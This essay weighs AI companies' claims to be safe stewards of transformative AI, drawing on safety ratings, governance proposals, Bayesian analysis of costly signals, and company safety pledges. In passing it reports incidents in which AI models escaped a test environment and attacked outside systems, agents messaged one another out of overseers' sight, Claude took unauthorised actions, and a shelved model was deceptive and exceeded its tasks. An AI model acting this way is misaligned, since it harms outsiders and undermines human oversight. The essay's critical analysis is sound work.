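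A quick test for several of these faults is to replace the company's name with a rival's and ask whether the rival could sign the result. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's founders made a very similar case after leaving OpenAI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and Musk or Zuckerberg could sign that too. Such arguments may well be true, but they support every company that makes them, so they can't show that one company should build transformative AI rather than another.

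Some statements do pass the test because no rival could truthfully make them. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic was the only one of nine leading companies to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions its models receive) and a specification of how its models should behave. But this has little bearing on whether Anthropic could control a system more capable than its own staff, so a company can pass the test with specific but irrelevant facts.

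### Alternatives other than a worse rival

Companies set aside a halt more readily than any other alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with the companies that one developer's exit would achieve little, writing that if Altman shut OpenAI down, some other company or nation would destroy the world instead. Anthropic uses nearly the same premise to justify staying in the race, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must take the decision away from companies. They think a workable plan can't depend on Altman's cooperation. In their view, policymakers would need advice from specialists in chips, data centres and monitoring other countries, and people who are good at training models should have no veto.

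A company can't dismiss a pause just by showing that its own withdrawal would be futile. It has to estimate the chance that governments could agree on a pause and enforce it, and say whether its own lobbying and progress make that more or less likely. It should also account for the downsides of a pause, including delays to medical and economic benefits.

A national government could also build the technology itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. This would at least put elected officials formally in charge. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that their control would be democratic in practice. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. AGI could also automate policing, propaganda and much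 of an army, making it easier for whoever ran the project to seize power. Even if American voters kept control, about 96% of the world's population would have no say.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project that several democracies would own and oversee together. It is modelled on Intelsat, through which countries jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement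 of two-thirds of the founders. With those nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take over.

The author expects a monopoly of this kind to leave more time for slowing down at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time. But the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so AGI would arrive sooner. The author would gladly accept the earlier arrival in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. The main worries are bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power, and the author admits that the membership is unjust to most of humanity. A United Nations project would be more legitimate, but Forethought considers it less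 feasible and more likely to be deadlocked in the Security Council.

Bostrom prefers to keep AGI in companies, under government regulation, and to let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Foreign powers that might otherwise race against the company or threaten it would then own part of it and want its property rights to survive. The host government could still block a product or shut down development until the company met safety standards, but would promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom thinks today's arrangements already come fairly close to this. Anthropic's share sale moved them somewhat closer, although wide ownership spreads control only if the shares carry votes.

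Bostrom also compares competing arrangements on the same measure, which the companies rarely do. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, which is one minus the American share of world population. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, so open investment would be slightly more equal. The comparison is clear enough to dispute. The second figure is an estimate, wealthier shareholders would have more influence, and the coefficient doesn't measure whether the system is safe. A company that compared itself with a government project on ownership alone would be choosing a measure that favors it.

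The stewardship claim combines building transformative AI with controlling it, while these proposals separate the two. Forethought's project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the AI. So even if Anthropic is right that its engineers are the safest available, the best arrangement might still be for them to work under someone else's control.

### What the existing ratings measure

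Outsiders have compared the companies, most thoroughly in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

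| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
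| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Anthropic's lead supports the premise that it takes more care than its rivals, but most of that lead comes from areas such as governance and openness. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. This area is the closest to the stewardship claim, but it makes up only a sixth of the overall score. One expert complained of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

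Small changes in score between editions mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and the institute had added two indicators and a new panel member between the two editions. The fall of xAI from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take seriously, although this was also the first time xAI did not return the survey, so the experts had less information.

The biggest weakness of the Future of Life Institute's assessment, as the institute acknowledges, is that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It leaves out spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely reveal it, and it may undervalue safety culture. The experts also give credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025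 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a careful company could reasonably reject that call.

An incident at OpenAI shows how much a method based on public documents can miss. Experts had judged OpenAI's risk assessment the broadest in the July edition. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI researchers then revealed that AI agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since 12 May. The institute collected evidence for three more weeks after that date, but nobody could have learned of the messages from public documents.

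The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who let anyone download their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral's customers can add their own safety controls, and the company argues that it is also risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The objection has some merit where an indicator rewards a developer for stopping users from removing safeguards, which is much harder once they have the model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Axios also points out that the institute has long wanted aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share that concern. A panel of sceptics might well have graded more leniently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much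 the experts disagreed.

The larger American companies have mostly answered in general terms. After the December edition, OpenAI said that it shares its safety frameworks and research and tests its models rigorously, and Google DeepMind said that its safety work would keep pace with its models' abilities. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically. In the replies quoted in The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), none of the three companies disputed a particular grade.

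Other ratings exist, but they are not fully independent of one another. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates the companies' published safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, has tracked what companies do to avert catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and some of its research tracking from AI Lab Watch. If all three ranked the same company first, that would be weaker confirmation than if three separate investigations did.

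None of these ratings includes a pause, a government project or an international project among the candidates, and the index gives no probability of catastrophe for anyone. The ratings can help show which company is ahead, but a company needs other evidence to show that any company should be building transformative AI.

### When the best available is not good enough

The index's experts grade companies against fixed standards, so they can rank a company first and still mark it down, as they did with Anthropic. One expert called its plan for reducing extreme risks "sensible but entirely inadequate", and the panel found that none of the three leading companies had an explicit strategy for existential safety. Mowshowitz similarly considers Anthropic the best of the available companies but possibly still not good enough.

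On military work, Anthropic is clearly more careful than xAI. Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost a contract over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while xAI has committed itself to military AI "without ideological constraints". Yet when an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He added that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Someone could prefer Anthropic's limits to xAI's and still think that a supplier of such systems should know how the military uses them.

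If a government had to consult the head of a leading AI company, Yudkowsky and Soares would suggest Hassabis as the least bad option, because in their experience he keeps his word. They call this recommendation low-confidence and purely relative. In absolute terms, they think anyone who has not started a company that might destroy the world begins with a large advantage in credibility.

One option always ranks first, however bad they all are, so the justification also needs a limit on risk. A speaker quoted in The Independent's coverage of the December 2025 index proposed one in a hundred million a year, far below the risks that companies admit to. A 5% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years is about 0.5% a year, or roughly 500,000 times that limit. A company might defend a much looser limit because AI could also save a great many lives, but it would have to state that limit and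 explain why people who get no vote in the company should accept it.

Defenders can object that a limit on risk gives no guidance if every option exceeds it. If a pause is impossible and every developer is dangerous, the least dangerous one still seems the right choice. That may be true, but the limit would change what the company does next. A company that admits its risk is above any acceptable level has reason to spend much more of its money on making a pause possible. It also has little reason to assume that the decision to continue is its to make.

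### Conditions for slowing down, stopping or yielding

The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, but their proposals do not settle what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

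OpenAI once went further, promising in its Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, gives the reason as concern that AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but one example of a trigger is that the other project is more likely than not to succeed within two years. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

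This promise is unusually generous because the other project only has to be safe enough, not safer than OpenAI. OpenAI would therefore give up the lead to avoid a race even if it thought itself slightly more careful. The promise also includes a probability and a time period, which most companies' promises lack.

The weakness is that OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions hold. If someone had argued in 2026 that OpenAI should assist Anthropic, which ranks above it in the index, OpenAI could have replied that a company graded D+ for existential safety is not safety-conscious, that Anthropic's values differ from OpenAI's, or that Anthropic was unlikely to build AGI within two years. The Charter gives outsiders almost no way to refute these answers, and OpenAI's staff, as competitors, have a strong incentive to believe them. A stronger version would name an outside panel, state what evidence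 would show that a rival is close to building AGI, and specify the help, for example whether OpenAI would hand over computing capacity or unreleased models.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its new for-profit corporation adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions they had won. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the promise is missing from the corporation's certificate of incorporation, and that it would have to be there to bind the corporation legally. The attorneys general can enforce their own agreement with OpenAI, but they would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the promise, because OpenAI can settle the details case by case.

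In April 2026 Altman published five new principles, none of which includes the promise. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside. By June OpenAI (2026) was describing the five principles as guiding its work, but the Charter was still on its website in August. Altman had also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but his statement doesn't mention the old promise or explain why it was left out. In September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on its mission and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. Until OpenAI does so, it would be unwise to count the promise in the company's favour.

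### Who has to prove what

Some defenders of the companies think these demands are one-sided. The disagreement came up in a forum debate about whether Anthropic had broken an early promise. A critic argued that a company building something that might cause human extinction owes society more than the normal standard of discussion. In the critic's view, the company should make firm commitments, keep them, and justify its decisions to the people it endangers.

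Another participant replied that the critic was relying on a distinction between acting and not acting. Anthropic presumably believes that its absence could also lead to extinction. If so, anyone who tries to stop it is also gambling with everyone's lives and should give an equally careful argument. Critics who rely on weak evidence or quotations out of context have not done so. The participant also denied that the critic spoke for humanity. Hardly anyone had asked for this explanation, the participant argued, and the largest group with an active interest in Anthropic was probably its customers, who mostly wanted it to release more models.

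The point about stopping is a good one, because a delay could lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented, or put a more reckless developer in front. Someone who wants the law to close a company should have to estimate those harms. Yudkowsky and Soares's essay also falls short of the list at the start of this section. They name their alternative, a global halt, but don't estimate how likely governments are to agree to it or what enforcing it might lead to. Forethought and Bostrom come closer, since both set out the drawbacks of the arrangements they prefer.

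But the two burdens are not equal. The company holds most of the evidence, including test results and incident records, and only the company can publish it. It can also act alone, whereas a critic has to persuade a legislature that will also hear from the company's lobbyists. Nobody can reverse extinction, whereas a government can usually end a mistaken pause, although it may not recover a lost lead. Customers' demand for more models is weak evidence of what everyone else would accept, because most of the people at risk have never bought anything from Anthropic.

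Critics don't need an alternative plan to point out an error in a company's argument. But if they propose a halt or a government project, they should give probabilities, drawbacks and conditions for changing course, just as the company should.

Amodei accepted much of the company's side of this when he called for AI to be regulated like drugs. People can also die when a good drug is delayed, and regulators have to take that into account, but the manufacturer still has to run the trials.

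## What a company's conduct shows

Outsiders cannot test in advance how Anthropic or OpenAI would behave with a technology that made it enormously powerful. They have to guess by looking at what the company has already done and asking what kind of company would do that.

### What one act can show

In a simplified example, a developer is either careful, giving up money or position to reduce the danger, or purely commercial, taking precautions only when they are profitable. An observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either, then sees it delay a product over safety. If a careful company would do that 60% of the time and a commercial one 30% of the time, then out of 100 companies of each kind, 60 careful ones and 30 commercial ones would delay. The observer should now put the chance that this company is careful at 60 in 90, or two in three.

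Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds after the act = odds before it × (chance that a careful company does it ÷ chance that a commercial one does)

In the example, the ratio in brackets is 2. A sceptic who began with one chance in five that the company was careful would multiply odds of 1 to 4 by 2 and end at one chance in three. If a commercial company would have delayed 55% of the time, the ratio would be 1.09, and even odds would rise to 52%. Releasing on schedule is also evidence. In the original example, 40% of careful companies and 70% of commercial ones would do it, so the chance that the company is careful would fall from 50% to 36%.

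A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a company's motives because a company with other motives would be less willing to do it. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. An employer can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find degrees easier to earn. High cost alone isn't enough. Careful and commercial developers both build data centres that cost billions, so building one doesn't show which kind of developer a company is.

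Even if outsiders knew a company's motives perfectly, they could not be sure how it would handle transformative AI. A sincere company can still lose control of its model, and one that gives up a contract this year may not give up its whole lead when far more is at stake.

### Why a long list adds less than it seems

Nine acts that each double the odds would turn even odds into 512 to 1 only if the acts were independent, meaning that once you know what kind of company it is, knowing about one act doesn't help you predict another. In practice, a single business decision can produce many of these acts. A commercial company that finds a cautious reputation good for recruitment and sales will publish long safety reports, filter its models strictly and make speeches about regulation.

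Suppose that a commercial company that has already delayed one product would take the next cautious step 55% of the time, against 60% for a careful company. Together the two acts raise the chance that the company is careful to about 69%. Multiplying 2 by 2, as if the acts were independent, would give 80%.

A bigger problem is that companies and their critics choose which acts to cite. Suppose a company faces 40 decisions a year in which safety and profit conflict. A careful company chooses safety in 60% of them, or 24 on average, and a commercial one in 30%, or 12 on average. If the company publishes a list of nine safe decisions, a careful company will almost always have enough to fill it, and a commercial one will about nine times in ten. A reader who thought the company equally likely to be either kind should therefore raise the probability that it is careful only to about 53%. A critic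 could list nine failures just as easily, since even the careful company has 16 on average. To tell the two kinds of company apart, a reader would need to know the share of decisions that were safe, which neither list gives.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Two such lists appeared within three days in October 2026. Anthropic had just answered criticism of its draft federal bill, and on 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. His underlying question, as Mowshowitz puts it, was what Anthropic even is. Calvin listed nine things the company had done:

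- set up a team to design its own chips
- made deals for $500 billion of computing capacity
- reached the point where Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks
- spent huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research
- dropped its promises to slow or stop on its own, in version 3 of the RSP
- created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside the RSP, with no binding rules on using models inside the company
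- told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration
- commented that "you can't do safety from second place"
- circulated the draft bill

Amodei replied on 21 October with a post on X that drew more than 800,000 views that day, according to Constantin. He thanked Calvin, agreed that some of the examples were mistakes, and offered nine decisions from the same year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer:

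- playing a key role in California's SB 53
- putting very strict biological safeguards on its models
- holding back its Mythos models from February to June
- publishing his June call for binding regulation
- refusing the Pentagon's terms
- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing long reports on its models
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

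Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment about second place and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for them. Mowshowitz reads him as adding that a company making this many decisions should expect some errors. Amodei defended the new RSP and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He said the chips, the computing deals, Claude's share of the work and the spending on research were ordinary business for a frontier company and predated his call to slow the field down.

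He is mostly right about the ordinary business, though it doesn't help him much. A careful company that believed in the race to the top would want to be at the frontier, so it would buy the same chips as a commercial one. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so an observer can learn almost nothing about motive from these items, though they may show something about acceleration. A company with this strategy can therefore show its motives only where safety and commercial success conflict.

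### Checking the two lists

The dispute with the Pentagon is Amodei's best evidence, because outsiders could watch it happen, Anthropic lost a contract, and xAI made the opposite choice with the same customer. Most purely commercial suppliers would probably have signed, though one might have refused in the hope of gaining admirers.

The Mythos delay is harder to assess. Anyone can confirm that general release came in June, but only Anthropic's records could show that the models were ready in February. In the meantime, a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is plausible, since Constantin notes that by October Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But releasing a model that good at hacking before its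 safeguards were ready could have led to lawsuits and government action, so a company with purely commercial motives might also have waited.

Amodei says rivals tell customers that Anthropic's biological safeguards are too strict. A reviewer could check this by asking the customers. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the safeguards as a long effort across many departments and is unsure they were worth all the energy. His account is decent evidence that the safeguards were a burden on the company.

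Anthropic's support for SB 53 seems to have required less sacrifice. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that frameworks like the RSP served as a foundation for the law. California was therefore asking developers to do something Anthropic already did, and a company may want its rivals to bear the same costs. The legislators who negotiated the law could say whether Anthropic wanted a stronger one.

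Support for export controls also has a commercial explanation, because the controls hold back Chinese competitors. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI stopped supporting them, so commercial interest alone doesn't settle why a company would. He accepts that the actions Amodei lists required substantial sacrifices and sees no nefarious scheme behind any of them, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The gift of stock is the largest in dollar terms, worth about $48 billion at the valuation private investors gave Anthropic earlier in the year. It suggests generosity, but not necessarily a willingness to delay a model.

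As for Calvin's list, Williams and Freund confirm that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which they describe as a way to meet its legal obligations, but they don't assess his complaint about its contents. The letter to Congress had some basis in fact. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic was deliberately testing the models without their normal cyber safeguards, and that in one case an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Calvin objected to Anthropic concluding from this that the incidents were no evidence of misaligned goals. A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached a stranger's computer without explaining why the model attacked it.

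### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The change to the RSP is the most important item on either list, because promising to stop is about the biggest sacrifice a developer can make to show its intentions. Earlier versions grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels and committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if a model was about to need the next level before its safeguards were ready.

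Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and ended that promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

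The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that once AI can do enough research to compress two years of progress into one, every developer should protect its models well enough to stop theft by the best-resourced governments. Anthropic itself promises only ambitious research projects on security, closer monitoring of its AI development, and other internal measures.

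Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with a model that capable can make such an argument and Anthropic can't yet. If a rival merely introduces a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

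This leaves out a close race against a less careful rival, the situation Anthropic's leaders describe when they explain why they can't stop.

In exchange, Anthropic promises a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. It says it will admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models make the added risk small. When a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparing its models with other companies', the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

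Karnofsky led the rewrite, and had helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says he was mainly correcting design flaws, including rules that he thinks distorted safety work. He wanted the policies to push developers to build safeguards in time and to give legislators tested practices to adopt, and he says a pause by one company was never a core aim. The next level of the old policy would have required Anthropic, perhaps within two years, to protect its models from state-backed thieves. He sees no realistic way to do that without a pause that could last years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He also expects a long period in which developers can neither show that their models are safe nor convince the world that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that stopped then would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky accepts, however,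 that Anthropic is responsible for letting people believe its commitments were binding.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version, where it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version to allow weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Even so, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead.

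Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favour it on balance. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying release won't get the same reaction. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promise without the added openness. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

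Dropping the pledge is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives than its critics suggest, because a careful company that agreed with Karnofsky would drop it, and so would one motivated by profit. The greater loss is that outsiders will have less evidence in future. Under the old policy, a company that reached a threshold unprepared had to stop, invoke the escape clause or break its word, and everyone could have drawn conclusions from its choice.

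The timing of the changes gives critics a better argument. Under the previous version, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Something similar happened in 2025. In March, about two months before it first applied its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May it also narrowed the level 3 security standard to leave out sophisticated insiders.

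Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and people often notice what is wrong with a rule only when they have to apply it. But a commercial company would also loosen rules just before they became expensive. If Anthropic were only learning from experience, some of the changes should add to its obligations, and a few do. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, although it judged that the threshold had not been crossed. The July revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, loosens its obligations. AI that greatly speeds up research doesn't count as crossing the new threshold if overall progress would otherwise have slowed and the AI only keeps it steady. The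 revision also says Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover, which leaves the decision to the company.

### Pauses under pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work in 2026. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), which reprints a Fortune newsletter. Anthropic paused some training after Claude's unauthorised actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before going back, Axios reported on 1 September.

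These pauses are weak evidence of motive, because a commercial company whose product had just broken into other people's computers would also stop to fix it. The conditions for returning to normal work are better evidence, particularly if they kept engineers away from products after press coverage had died down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

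OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. It had planned to release the model in October 2026. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

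Anyone who credits Anthropic for holding back Mythos should credit OpenAI for this, but both decisions also have a commercial explanation. Business customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and after the Hugging Face incident, another would have been especially damaging. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. I would put the ratio above 1 but well below the 2 of the worked example. To estimate it better, a reviewer would need to see the test scores, the standard as OpenAI wrote it before testing, and any arguments inside the company for releasing the model anyway.

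Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei announced the pause in an essay on 30 November, saying that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No published rule forced the company to do this, and its shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, when disappointing investors would be expensive. But the MisAnthropic Statement was also less than two weeks old, so looking careful was unusually valuable. A pause on release doesn't stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally, so how much Anthropic gives up depends on how long the pause lasts and what the company does in the meantime.

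Karpf had raised a similar doubt about Amodei's September call to slow the whole field, which came while Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Yet Altman and Musk, who were behind, responded favourably, and they would have had little reason to if the plan simply kept them there. They may have hoped to use the time to catch up, or thought that agreeing in public committed them to nothing.

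### Promises at the other companies

Broken promises are often more informative than good deeds, because the company chose the standard itself. They also vary in degree. Missing a deadline by a month is different from abandoning the promise, and both are different from openly withdrawing it before it is due. The table applies these distinctions to a small sample of promises, which may not be representative.

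| Company | Promise | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready (2023) | Dropped in February 2026, with reasons | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic | Define each safety level's tests by the time it builds models at the level below (2023) | Dropped in March 2025, with reasons | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI | Give 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence (2023) | Former staff said the team never got close; OpenAI dissolved it in 2024 | Apparently broken |
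| Google DeepMind | Publish reports on significant new models (2023) | Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the public in March 2025, weeks before its report | Late, though Google disagrees |
| Meta | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Published that month | Kept |
| xAI | Publish a final safety framework within three months of its February 2025 draft | Published in August 2025 | Late |

The OpenAI entry is the most serious. The company announced the 20% figure in July 2023, when it launched a team to work on superintelligence, and the promise helped it recruit researchers. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI never published an account of what the team received, so outsiders still have to rely on those sources. OpenAI could have kept its promise to spend money on safety whatever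 its rivals did, so the reasoning behind Anthropic's withdrawal doesn't excuse OpenAI.

Google's defence was that the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. That is a fair point about wording, but people were already using the model, and the reports are meant to tell users and researchers about its dangers. In August 2025, dozens of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international safety commitments. Google denied the accusation.

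Meta and xAI show why keeping a promise to publish a framework doesn't mean much on its own. Meta published its framework on time and said in it that it would stop developing a system if it couldn't reduce the system's critical risks. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Meta was among the companies that had weakened or abandoned such pledges. xAI also published on time, in February 2025, but its framework was only a draft and covered unspecified future systems.

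Anthropic now ties its safeguards to its rivals' behaviour, as OpenAI did earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company reserves this right, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

### How to draw up a complete register

An outside reviewer could replace these partial lists with a register of every safety promise a developer has made and what became of it. The reviewer would first decide which kinds of statement to include, such as safety policies, pledges to governments, testimony and executives' public posts, and then collect every one made since a fixed date. The reviewer would need archived copies because companies rewrite their websites. Former employees could identify promises the company made to staff but never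 published.

For each promise, the reviewer would record the exact words, the date, any deadline or condition, and what would count as keeping it. The reviewer should write down that last item before anybody looks up the outcome, because otherwise a sympathetic reviewer will read vague promises more generously than a hostile one. Two people could then judge each outcome separately and publish their disagreements. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors, with its replies printed beside the entries.

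Anthropic keeps a public log of the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has reported four ways it fell short of the first version, including tests that finished three days late and tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In April 2026 it also reported meeting two of its roadmap goals. One of these required it only to launch a set of ambitious security projects, not to finish them.

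The log also shows why someone else should keep the register. In May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of dropping a promise from 2023. In its March 2025 changes, Anthropic had replaced the promise to define tests in advance with a general commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds. The changelog at the back of the policy acknowledges the replacement, but Anthropic's online summary mentions the new commitment and not the old promise. A reader who checked only the summary would not have learned that a promise had been removed.

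The register would also need to include decisions that no promise covered. For every major model, the reviewer would record when it was ready, when the company released it, who argued for delay and what happened. This would supply the total number of cases, which Calvin's and Amodei's lists lack. Most of this information exists only in internal records, so the reviewer would need access to them.

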